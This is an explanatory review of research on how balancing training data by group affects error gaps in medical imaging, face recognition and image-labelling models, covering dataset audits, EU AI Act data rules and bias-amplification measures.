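Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the loss to structural differences between male and female X-rays. But a model can be equally accurate for groups that look quite different, so only some differences matter. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose that these are differences in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which a network converts an image or text before its last layer makes the prediction. If two groups with the same label have similar representations, what the last layer learns from one will also work for the other. If their representations are far apart, the last layer needs examples of both groups.

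In one experiment, a model had to sort handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and the share of red digits in the training data made almost no difference to accuracy on red digits. But the model does need to recognise which digit it is looking at, and reducing the share of digits under 5 sharply lowered accuracy on those digits.

A theorem in the paper makes the idea precise for two models that share a representation and differ only in their last layers, which developers have trained on different group mixes. Let ε be the largest difference between the two groups, among cases with the same label, in the probability that the representation falls in any given region. Then for group a,

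|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|,

where Acc₁ and Acc₂ are the overall accuracies of the two models. When the groups' representations nearly coincide, changing the mix can't do much to one group's accuracy unless it changes overall accuracy too. The bound applies if accuracy gives equal weight to both labels, or if the groups have the same mix of labels. It is a limit on the effect, so a large ε does not guarantee that the group's share will matter.

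Alloula and colleagues then tested the idea on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. For each attribute, they made 11 training sets of the same size, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not this last stage of training included any. A skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when trained on none of them. The distance between representations predicted how much additional data from a group would help. Neither the group's scarcity in the earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it predicted this consistently.

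The models in these tests had already seen both groups in an earlier stage of training, which reduces the effect of removing one later. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times larger. The correlation with distance remained, ranging from 0.33 to 0.93 across the from-scratch tests and others in which they retrained the whole network. They also found that, in two large radiology models built by other researchers, balancing the training data by sex or race made little difference, while balancing it by the angle or type of X-ray raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points.

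This helps to explain why removing women from the training data had so little effect in NIH, even though a patient's sex can be detected from the images. The proxy score in the table comes from a separate model trained only to detect sex. A model trained to detect disease may represent sick men and sick women in much the same way, which would let it apply what it learned from men to women. False labels change this by making sex useful for predicting the label. No one has tested this explanation on the NIH models of Ceccon and colleagues, but it fits both columns of results.

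A large imbalance also produced no detectable gap in a study of brain scans. Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2022), in *Bias in Machine Learning Models Can Be Significantly Mitigated by Careful Training*, used models to diagnose autism in a dataset that was 87% male. After carefully preparing the data and tuning the models, they found no statistically significant difference in AUC between the sexes. However, the average AUC for autism from scans alone was only 0.63, not far above guessing, so the models performed poorly for both sexes.

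### Auditing a dataset before training

If neither a group's share of the training data nor its absence reliably predicts an error gap, an audit of that data has to measure more than group sizes. Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile with three numbers. The first is the advantaged group's share of the dataset minus the disadvantaged group's. The second is the proxy score from the table. The third, meant to reveal label bias, requires training a trial model and measuring how well it separates positives from negatives within each group and across the two groups. This number rises when the disadvantaged group's positives and negatives are harder to separate.

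Adding any one kind of bias to a dataset raised the matching score and left the others fairly steady, though the label score barely moved on Compas. The profiles also helped identify a useful remedy. Adult's profile for marital status showed strong proxies and signs of label bias, and removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced the gaps. The same step did almost nothing on Folktables, where the proxies were weak.

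The profile's first number measures balance, so a dataset can score badly even if it represents its population exactly. The label score does not separate faulty labels from outcomes that are harder to predict in one group. It can also miss consistent errors. In the nursing example, every record from B was four days too low. This left the ranking of patients within B unchanged, so comparing how well a model ranks patients within each group would not reveal the error. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell a biased dataset from an accurate record of a real difference. They also set no thresholds for how much bias is too much, so for now the profile is useful mainly for comparing datasets.

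*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool built by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to audit medical data for a different problem. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its journal publication in July 2026. G-AUDIT searches for shortcuts, which are features that happen to go with the label in one dataset but may not elsewhere. If one hospital sends in most of the cancer images and stamps its name on them, a model can do well by using the stamp.

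G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y,

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H measures uncertainty. It is how much less uncertain someone would be about the diagnosis after learning the attribute. Detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the image or text itself. An attribute is a likely shortcut when both scores are high, because the model can then find it and gains something by using it.

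In a set of 25,331 skin lesion images, the year and the height and width of the image were the attributes with the highest combined scores, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic produced it. Sex and skin colour had utility close to zero. To test how much a shortcut could reduce performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, linked it to the diagnosis during training and reversed the link in the test. When the mark had the level of utility they had measured for the real attributes, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since a model can always detect the mark and the link is completely reversed in the test.

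A model may work better on some skin colours than on others even if skin colour has low utility. Utility concerns the link between an attribute and the label, and a group can be scarce or difficult to diagnose without any such link. In their audit of stigmatising language in medical notes, Drenkow and colleagues found that medical specialty was a more likely shortcut than race or sex on two of the three tasks. They similarly warn that results could still differ between groups, because some specialties see mostly patients of one race or only one sex.

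A real sign of disease should also have high utility and be easy to detect, so a clinician has to judge which high-scoring attributes are flaws. Drenkow and colleagues therefore describe the tool's results as hypotheses about risk. Some evidence suggests that such hypotheses are worth following up. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of the method by training hundreds of models, and found that the screening reliably picked out nearly invisible marks that had biased the models. A developer can run the audit once for each dataset and task, before choosing a model, but still has to test the finished model to find out whether it has an error gap.

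### Data duties in the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

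The 2024 text applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The original dates apply unless that postponement has taken effect.

Ceccon and colleagues criticise the law for not specifying how a provider should look for bias or how much effort is enough. Their results suggest that effort would be most useful on label bias and on the testing data. Label bias, which is covered by the requirement that data be free of errors, did more damage in their experiments than a missing group. Representativeness probably matters more in the testing data than in the training data, because a test set without women cannot show how a model treats them. They recommend that developers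 with few well-labelled records from a disadvantaged group save them for testing. Even full compliance with Article 10 would establish only that the datasets meet its requirements. The Act covers the accuracy of the system separately, in Article 15.

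## Balanced training sets in face recognition

The X-ray researchers made their training data less balanced to see whether a performance gap would appear. Face recognition already has such a gap, because most systems work less well for women than for men. The large photo collections used for training also contain more men, so some researchers have suggested that using equal numbers of men and women would close the gap.

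### How a face matcher makes mistakes

A face matcher decides whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and the matcher computes a similarity score s from the two lists. If s reaches a threshold τ, the matcher reports a match. Border gates use this method to compare a traveller's face with the photograph stored in a passport, and phones use it to recognise their owners.

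Researchers call two photographs of one person a genuine pair and photographs of two different people an impostor pair, even if nobody is pretending to be anyone. For a group g, the rates of false matches and false non-matches are

FMR(g) = P(s ≥ τ | impostor pair from g),

FNMR(g) = P(s < τ | genuine pair from g).

A false match could unlock a phone for a stranger, and a false non-match could stop a traveller who is holding their own passport. Raising the match threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

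Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that a working system needs one threshold for everyone, but most studies still choose a separate threshold for each group. As with the X-ray models, a shared threshold can produce different error rates for groups whose scores differ, and choosing separate thresholds can hide that gap. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews work at two American universities that found women had higher impostor scores and lower genuine scores than men in three ethnic groups, so women tended to get more false matches and more false non-matches.

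Matching is a different task from guessing someone's sex from one photograph, which is what the well-known *Gender Shades* study tested in 2018.

### Seven mixes of men and women

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, tested the proposal. They made seven training sets from each of two public collections, VGGFace2 (41% of the photographs are of women) and MS1MV2 (about a third are). The seven were the full collection, a balanced version with the surplus men removed, and five smaller sets, all the same size, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% women.

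They trained the same type of network on every set with each of three loss functions, the quantities that training minimises, for a total of 42 training runs. Softmax loss is low when the network correctly identifies which person in the training set a photograph shows. Combined margin loss also requires each photograph to be closer to its own person than to anyone else by a fixed margin. Triplet loss uses three photographs at a time, and training with it moves two photographs of one person closer together and a photograph of someone else further away.

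Albiero and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of genuine pairs that the matcher accepts when it wrongly accepts 1 in 100,000 impostor pairs. A difference in this accuracy is therefore a difference in the false non-match rate. They do not state whether they used the same threshold for men and women.

The table shows men's accuracy minus women's, in percentage points, on MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photographs.

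| Loss function | Training collection | Caucasian, full set | Caucasian, balanced set | African American, full set | African American, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | VGGFace2 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 21.3 | 9.8 |
| Softmax | MS1MV2 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Combined margin | VGGFace2 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 9.3 | 10.6 |
| Combined margin | MS1MV2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Triplet | VGGFace2 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
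| Triplet | MS1MV2 | 11.1 | 4.9 | 10.9 | 9.1 |

With softmax loss, balancing VGGFace2 cut the accuracy gap between African American men and women by more than half, but balancing MS1MV2 widened it. Balancing MS1MV2 raised women's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.3%, but it raised men's accuracy more.

Albiero and colleagues also tested the matchers on high-quality photographs taken at Notre Dame and on IJB-B, a difficult set of celebrity pictures from the web. One matcher failed completely on IJB-B. In the other 23 comparisons, balancing narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women 16 times and widened it 7 times, though some of the changes were tiny. Men still had higher accuracy in 22 of the 24 tests of matchers trained on balanced sets.

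Removing men also made the training sets smaller, which complicates these comparisons. The five sets of equal size avoid this problem. The next table gives the gaps for the most accurate combination, MS1MV2 with combined margin loss. A negative number means that accuracy was higher for women.

| Test photographs | 100% women in training | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, Caucasian | −6.80 | 1.02 | 1.79 | 2.70 | 4.56 |
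| MORPH, African American | −3.56 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.93 |
| Notre Dame | −0.36 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| IJB-B | 15.93 | 13.99 | 24.59 | 20.43 | 18.40 |

The paper's abstract states that the gap is smallest when the training set has more male than female images, but its tables show the opposite. In all four rows above, the gap is smallest when 75% of the training images are of women. Across all the loss functions and collections, again leaving out the failed matcher, the smallest gap came from a mostly or entirely female set in 18 of 23 cases, from an even split in four, and from a mostly male set in one. The paper's conclusion agrees with the tables about the most accurate combination. The error in the abstract may come from confusing the gap with average accuracy, which was sometimes highest with a mostly male set.

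Albiero and colleagues found that training on more photographs of women did not always improve accuracy on women. Accuracy on men was highest with all-male training in 20 of 24 cases, but accuracy on women was highest with all-female training in only 6. With softmax loss and VGGFace2, replacing a quarter of an all-female training set with photographs of men raised accuracy on African American women by 14 points. The network apparently learned something from men's faces that helped it distinguish women's. Since each combination was trained only once, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

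### The same photographs with a different loss function or network

The choice of loss function affected the gap about as much as balancing did. When models were trained on the same photographs, the full MS1MV2 collection, the gap for Caucasians was 11.1 points with triplet loss, 8.5 with softmax loss and 0.4 with combined margin loss.

Switching from softmax loss to combined margin loss reduced errors for both women and men, but men's errors fell by a larger proportion. With softmax loss, the matcher wrongly rejected 16.9% of women's genuine pairs and 8.5% of men's, so the rate for women was about twice as high. With combined margin loss, it rejected 0.61% and 0.19%, so the rate for women was about three times as high.

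The network's design also matters. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) compared existing matchers at a shared threshold. With the same training data and loss function, the difference between men and women was smaller with a 100-layer network than with a 50-layer one for white people (7.1 points versus 9.6) and Indians (0.1 versus 4.0), but larger for Black people (3.2 versus 1.2).

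Linghu and colleagues compared a shallower and a deeper network, both trained on equal numbers of people from four ethnic groups. When each group had its own best threshold, the deeper network's accuracy was more even across groups on one test set. When all groups shared a threshold, both kinds of error were less even with the deeper network on all three test sets. Two researchers who set thresholds differently could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same two networks.

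Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, searched automatically for network designs that were both accurate and fair. They report finding models that beat other high-performing designs and existing bias-reduction methods on both accuracy and fairness, often by large margins. They conclude that biases are inherent to the designs. The search shows that design affects the gap in error rates between groups, but "inherent" is too strong, because a design has no error rate until someone trains it on data.

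### Leaving out an ethnic group

The mix of people in the training data can still matter. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained one matcher on a set with 7,000 people from each of four ethnic groups, and four more matchers on the same set with one group left out. They tested all five on 6,000 pairs of photographs from each group, half of which showed the same person in both photographs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each matcher classified correctly, using the dataset's names for the groups.

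| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 92.92 | 93.30 | 95.67 | 94.02 |
| Without African faces | 80.25 | 92.33 | 94.88 | 93.15 |
| Without Asian faces | 92.30 | 83.97 | 95.22 | 93.32 |
| Without Caucasian faces | 91.93 | 92.78 | 90.88 | 93.10 |
| Without Indian faces | 92.05 | 92.73 | 95.28 | 90.17 |

Each group's accuracy fell sharply when its own faces were left out of the training set. The drop was largest for African faces, at nearly 13 points, and smallest for Indian faces, at about 4. Leaving out a group also made the training set a quarter smaller, but that explains little of the loss, because accuracy for the remaining groups fell by less than one point. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *WIDER-FAIR* for face detection, the task of finding faces in a picture: excluding Black people from the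 training data increased the disparity between groups more than excluding any other ethnic group.

A group's absence can matter a great deal even if an equal share is not the best one. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained face matchers on 89 ethnic mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. Accuracy was more even across groups when 30% of the people were African and 23.3% came from each of the other groups than when every group had 25%. The most even result came from a set that was 25% African and 75% Asian. However, overall accuracy in the comparison of the 25% and 30% mixes was only about 75%, where guessing would give 50%, so the best mix for a modern system could be quite different.

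Gwilliam and colleagues also trained four recognition methods on one ethnic group at a time. The choice of group affected accuracy and fairness much more than the choice of method. This seems to conflict with the large effect of the loss function in the experiments by Albiero and colleagues. How much each factor appears to matter depends partly on how far the researchers vary it, and Gwilliam and colleagues made extreme changes to the data while comparing methods that performed similarly on it.

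### Closing a gap by making a group worse off

When Huber and colleagues left Caucasian faces out of the training data, measured bias went down, but so did accuracy for every group. One of their measures, the skewed error ratio, is the error rate of the worst-served group divided by that of the best-served group. It was 7.08/4.33 = 1.64 with all four groups in the training data and 9.12/6.90 = 1.32 without Caucasian faces. The ratio fell because Caucasians went from the best-served group to the worst-served.

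Philosophers call this levelling down. A traveller whom the gate rejects more often gains nothing from it, though someone who values equality for its own sake might still see an improvement in one respect. The failed matcher in the experiments by Albiero and colleagues is an extreme case. It accepted 0.01% of genuine pairs for both men and women, so it had no gap between them but was useless to everyone.

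Levelling down is harder to notice when a method is meant to improve the data. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* that a dataset with equal numbers of people from each group can still be unbalanced, because a network can learn more about a group from some people's photographs than from others'. They trained a classifier to score how strongly each face resembled its labelled ethnic group, then removed people with low scores from the groups with the lowest average scores. A high score means that the face is easy for the classifier to label, which may not mean that it is typical of a population.

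| Training data | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Skewed error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28,000 people | 96.67 | 94.88 | 94.22 | 93.38 | 1.99 |
| 14,000 chosen at random | 93.82 | 92.10 | 91.08 | 90.00 | 1.62 |
| 14,000 chosen by score | 92.01 | 91.83 | 92.20 | 90.95 | 1.16 |

The model in the last row has the most equal accuracy across groups, but it is less accurate for every group than the model trained on all 28,000 people. A developer who already has the full set would therefore make the matcher worse for everyone by cutting it to 14,000. If a developer could use only 14,000 people, choosing them by score instead of at random would raise accuracy by about one point for African and Asian faces and lower it by nearly two for Caucasian faces, with the same average. Removing only 1,000 people by score raised accuracy on African faces from 93.38% to 93.77%, but removing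 1,000 at random gave the same figure.

Synthetic photographs let developers choose the mix of groups in a training set without discarding anyone's pictures, but the trained model still has to be tested for bias. In *SynthFaces* (2026), a matcher trained on a balanced set of synthetic faces had an average skewed error ratio of 1.10 across five tests, compared with 1.53 for a matcher trained on another synthetic set. The matcher trained on the balanced set was less accurate overall, so the ratio alone does not show whether any group benefited. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) found that accuracy differed more between ethnic groups for models trained on synthetic faces than for models trained on real ones.

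A gap can also shrink while overall performance improves. Linghu and colleagues added a term to the loss function that pushes apart the most similar-looking people within each ethnic group. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every group has the same error rate. On one test set, with the 100-layer network and the same balanced training data, the coefficient for false matches fell from 0.64 to 0.34, and the share of genuine pairs accepted rose from 78.0% to 79.9%. With the 50-layer network, the coefficient fell only from 0.44 to 0.42. Linghu and colleagues do not publish each group's error rates, so one group could still have lost accuracy. Studies that report a smaller gap should also include those rates.

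### Hairstyles, beards and the visible face

If equal numbers do not give equal accuracy, the groups' photographs must differ in some other way, possibly in how much of the face they show. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports that the visible face filled 25% to 45% of the image for most women in MORPH, and 45% to 70% for most men. Women's faces are smaller on average, and their hair more often covers their ears and the sides of their faces.

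The researchers masked the outer parts of all the test images and paired each woman's photograph with a man's that showed a similar area of face. They used an existing matcher whose training data contained far more men than women. Among African Americans and Caucasians, women's false non-match rate fell to the same level as men's or slightly below it, and among Asians the gap narrowed. Women still had more false matches.

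The researchers changed only the test photographs, so imbalance in the training data cannot fully explain the gap in false non-matches. The imbalance may still contribute, since a network trained on more women might be better at matching faces partly covered by hair.

Wu and Bowyer found a less consistent pattern in everyday photographs. Matching the visible area narrowed the difference between men's and women's genuine scores for Asian, Black and white people but barely changed it for Indians. When they also excluded men with facial hair, the difference for Black people and Indians became larger than it was originally.

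Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced through balancing the training data?*, studied beards in a more controlled way. They found 5,000 men who each had 12 clean-shaven photographs and 12 with facial hair, and varied how many of each kind went into the training set. Every set in this experiment therefore contained the same men and the same number of photographs. They trained on each mix five times and measured how well the matcher separated genuine from impostor pairs:

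d′ = (mean genuine score − mean impostor score) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. A higher d′ means better separation.

Even with six photographs of each kind per man, differences between hairstyles remained. When both photographs in a pair showed a clean-shaven face, d′ was 5.34 for white men and 5.18 for Black men. When both showed facial hair, it was 5.65 for white men and 6.00 for Black men. An auditor would therefore conclude that the matcher worked better for white men if they tested only clean-shaven men, but better for Black men if they tested only men with facial hair.

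### What a balanced dataset should balance

The same problem affects test sets that are called balanced because they contain equal numbers of people from each group. Wu and Bowyer drew 50, 100 or 200 people from each of eight groups and found that the number made no significant difference to the scores. They argue that a fair test set should balance the things that make a photograph hard to match, such as head pose, brightness and image quality, and should have equally reliable identity labels for each group.

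They built a test set on these principles from VGGFace2, which was also the source of BFW, an existing balanced set. At a threshold set using white men's scores, Asian women's false match rate was 53 times that of white men on BFW and 16 times on the new set. Much of the gap on BFW seems to have come from the photographs it happened to include, but a large gap remained on the new set.

*Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues, 2025) examined 266 combinations of model, loss function and test set on the task of predicting sex from a photograph. The same model could favour men on one test set and women on another, although both sets had equal numbers of men and women. In one network, adding connections that let information skip layers improved accuracy on women and reduced it on men.

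Balancing the quality of test photographs helps isolate the matcher's contribution to a gap between groups, but it can hide what users experience. If border cameras take darker pictures of one group, that group will face more recognition errors at the gate, and a test set with equal lighting will not reveal this. An airport choosing a matcher therefore also needs a test set of photographs like those its own cameras take.

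The best choice of training data is less clear. Linghu and colleagues compared their balanced training set with a larger one whose ethnic mix resembles that of the world's population. On BFW, the larger set made false non-matches more equal (their Gini coefficient fell from 0.20 to 0.13) but false matches less equal (theirs rose from 0.44 to 0.82). The larger set also had about 10,000 more people, so the ethnic mix may not explain all of the difference. A phone maker worried about strangers unlocking its phones and an airport worried about long queues could reasonably prefer different training sets.

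## Gender information in a model trained on balanced photographs

The face-recognition researchers balanced the number of people in each group. A stricter method is to balance the groups within every label, so that a photograph's label gives no clue to the gender of the person in it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, did this with two collections of everyday photographs. They then trained a ResNet-50 model on the balanced sets, and a second program could still guess people's gender from the model's outputs. ResNet-50 is small by today's standards, but later researchers have kept returning to the experiment.

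Each photograph in the first collection, imSitu, shows people doing something and is labelled with one verb. Photographs in the second, COCO, have labels for 80 kinds of object. Earlier work had found bias amplification in models trained on imSitu. The photographs showed women cooking twice as often as men, and the models predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men. Those models had to predict gender as well as the activity. Wang and colleagues asked whether a model that only had to name activities or objects would also amplify the bias, and whether balancing the data would prevent it.

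### Measuring leakage with an attacker

Two classifiers, called attackers, were trained to guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. The first used only the photograph's true labels, and its share of correct guesses on new examples is the dataset leakage, λ_D. The second used the image model's outputs, and its share of correct guesses is the model leakage, λ_M. Both attackers worked with equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

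Comparing these two numbers directly would be misleading, because an image model makes mistakes and mistakes can hide a link between label and gender. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model's predictions, and measured dataset leakage again. For accuracy they used the F1 score, which combines the share of real objects or activities that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Amplification at accuracy a is

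Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a).

A positive Δ means the model's outputs reveal more about gender than the labels would with the same number of random errors.

To balance the data, the researchers removed photographs of the gender that appeared more often with each label. This is easy in imSitu, where each photograph has one verb. COCO photographs often contain several labelled objects, so removing a photograph to balance the genders for chairs can unbalance them for cups. Some labels therefore still had a gender ratio of up to 1.08 to 1. The table compares models that did not have to predict gender. Leakage is in per cent and amplification in percentage points.

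| Training set | Photographs | Dataset leakage | Dataset leakage at the model's accuracy | Model leakage | Amplification | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 42.9 |

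After balancing, the imSitu labels were almost useless for guessing gender, but an attacker that used the model's outputs still guessed gender correctly three times in four. Amplification did not fall in either dataset.

That last result depends heavily on the random flipping, which removes a lot of gender information from the original labels but little from the balanced ones, because they contain little. Without flipping, amplification would have risen after balancing from 8.7 to 20.8 points in imSitu and from 2.7 to 10.1 in COCO. Random flips may also remove more gender information than a model's real mistakes do. If a model confuses cooking with another activity that mostly shows women, its answer is wrong but still suggests that the photo shows a woman. The amplification figures for the original data may therefore be too high.

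Model leakage doesn't have this problem, and its results are more mixed. In imSitu it fell only from 26.9 to 24.8 points above chance, but in COCO it fell by more than a third, from 20.5 to 13.2. So the COCO model trained on balanced data revealed less about gender, even though its amplification score was no better.

### Features that nobody labelled

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models pick up unlabelled features that correlate with gender. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and many of the cooking photographs also show unlabelled children. A model can learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking more often for women.

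Photographs contain many cues to gender. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers to predict gender from altered COCO photographs. When a black rectangle covered the person, the background alone gave an AUC of 70.8%, where 50% is chance. The average amounts of red, green and blue in the picture gave 58.0%, probably because many of the men are on grassy sports fields and many of the women are close to the camera. The results were similar when they repeated the masking experiments with equal numbers of men and women. They caution that a model trained for another task may not pick up these cues, and that the cues are not necessarily harmful.

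Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, selected COCO captions so that beds, frisbees and umbrellas each appeared equally often with men and with women, but some verbs were deliberately more common with one gender. In the most skewed version, 45 of the 50 captions about men and beds used a form of "lay" and 5 used a form of "sit", and the numbers were reversed for women. Two measures that used only gender and object gave 0.50, meaning no bias, however skewed the verbs were. A score based on an attacker that read the whole caption, with the gendered words hidden, rose from 0.64 to 0.89 as the skew increased.

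A dataset is therefore balanced only with respect to the attributes that someone counted. Finding equal numbers of men and women for every label rules out one kind of skew but not others. The imSitu model is a poor example of a biased model trained on unbiased data, because the data may be skewed in ways the audit did not measure. It also isn't clearly an example of a model trained on biased data, because if women appear with children more often in the photographs that people take, a dataset with the same pattern represents those photographs accurately.

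In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly. They used an image generator to paint over the people in COCO photographs, making one version of each scene with a man and one with a woman. Everything outside the painted area, labelled or not, was then equally common for both genders. They compared this training set with the original and with one balanced by removing photographs. Their amplification score also includes the attacker's confidence, so it isn't comparable with the earlier percentage points.

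| Network | Original photographs | Balanced by removing photographs | A man and a woman painted into every scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.4 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| Swin-T | 14.3 | 11.6 | 8.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 18.2 | 18.2 | 8.2 |

Repainting the people cut the score by about half, while removing photographs reduced it much less. Repainting also barely reduced accuracy, so a weaker model does not explain the improvement. This is good evidence that unlabelled surroundings account for a large part of the amplification. The remaining amplification is harder to interpret because these models also had to predict gender, and the generator may have given men and women different clothes.

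Another experiment by Hirota and colleagues shows how balancing can create a new hidden feature. They kept the real photographs and added, for each, a generated version with a person of the other gender. Most of the real photographs showed men, so most of the generated ones showed women, and the models seem to have learned to treat traces of the generator as a sign of a woman. To check this, the researchers repainted a random body part in each test photograph, which did not change the true ratio of 2.3 men to every woman. The ratio in ResNet-50's predictions fell from 3.7 to 1.5.

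### How much the leakage shows

In the original experiment, balancing removed 40% of the imSitu photographs and 73% of those in COCO, and models trained on the remaining photographs were less accurate. Wang and colleagues did not report a model trained on an equally small unbalanced set, so the fall in COCO's model leakage could be due to the smaller number of photographs instead of the balancing.

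A more serious difficulty is that the two attackers received different kinds of information. The one for the dataset received only whether each label was present, while the one for the model received a graded score for every possible label. Suppose a model names the right activity in every photograph but gives shaving a score of 0.02 for every man and 0.01 for every woman, which is always far too low to affect its answer. If the labels are balanced, dataset leakage is 50%, model leakage is 100% and amplification is 50 points. Yet the model's answers alone would show no difference between men and women.

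Wang and colleagues tested seven versions of the attacker, with different sizes and amounts of training, on the original COCO data. Model leakage ranged from 68.5% to 71.0%, so the result is unlikely to come from one unusual attacker. However, all seven versions took graded scores as input.

The model had also learned from ImageNet before it was trained on the balanced photographs. Meister and colleagues describe ImageNet as having known gender biases, so some of the features that distinguish men from women could have come from there. An auditor who checked only the balanced photographs would have missed most of the pictures that shaped the model.

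The learning procedure also made a large difference. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added a critic, a second network that learns to predict gender from the image model's internal representation, and penalised the image model when the critic succeeded. With the same balanced photographs, this adversarial training reduced model leakage from 74.8% to 57.5% in imSitu and from 63.2% to 54.9% in COCO. F1 fell by about four points on both datasets. So the training photographs did not determine how much gender information the model's outputs contained.

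Removing gender information may also remove things a model needs. When Meister and colleagues used a version of the method that blanks out parts of the picture, 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background, where many of the objects are.

Wang and colleagues' result shows that the model encodes gender, but not that it uses gender in its decisions or that it harmed anyone. They did not report whether it made more mistakes on women than on men, or how often it predicted each activity for each gender.

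Similar hidden features can affect a model's answers, however. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, drew a balanced set from the Compas data on reoffending, with 874 people for each combination of race (Black or white) and outcome (arrested again within two years or not). They trained a decision tree on age and four counts from people's criminal records, without race as an input. Half of each racial group had been arrested again, but the model predicted this for 46% of the Black defendants and 34% of the white ones.

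### Later measures of amplification

Leakage combines all the labels into one number, so a developer can't tell from it which label is responsible or what kind of mistake the model is making. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) separates cases where a person's gender affects which object or activity the model predicts from cases where the object or activity affects which gender it predicts.

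Wang and Russakovsky's example is a COCO model from the earlier work, which also predicted gender. Men appeared in 70% of the photographs with keyboards, but when the model predicted a keyboard, it also predicted a man 83% of the time. The fault lay in the gender predictions, because the model predicted men too often in photographs with keyboards. It predicted keyboards too rarely in photographs of men, although the 83% figure could suggest the opposite. The model also predicted "man" too often overall. When Wang and Russakovsky changed the cut-off to match the true share of men, the older amplification score fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

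Their own measure is based on how much a model strengthens the links between label and gender in its training data. A balanced dataset has no such links, so the score is zero whatever the model does. The score was zero for the balanced Compas data, despite the gap in the model's outputs.

Tokas and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both approaches. They train attackers in each direction, for example to predict the activity from the person's gender, and calculate

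DPA = (model bias − dataset bias) / (model bias + dataset bias),

where each bias is how well the attacker can predict. This makes the score depend on where the dataset started. A rise from 0 to 0.05 gives a DPA of 1, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives about 0.03, though Wang and colleagues would count both as the same increase. Tokas and colleagues consider the first more worrying, because the model has introduced a bias that the data did not have. That is a judgement about what matters, and someone concerned with the total amount of bias could reasonably prefer the simple difference.

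They also re-tested the leakage measure on balanced imSitu data with nine networks and found almost no amplification. This seems to contradict the original result. They scored their attackers differently, so the sizes are not comparable, but a different scale alone would not turn a large effect into almost nothing. Their attackers were given the models' final answers instead of graded scores, which may explain the difference. If so, much of the leakage in the original experiment was in score differences that did not change any answer.

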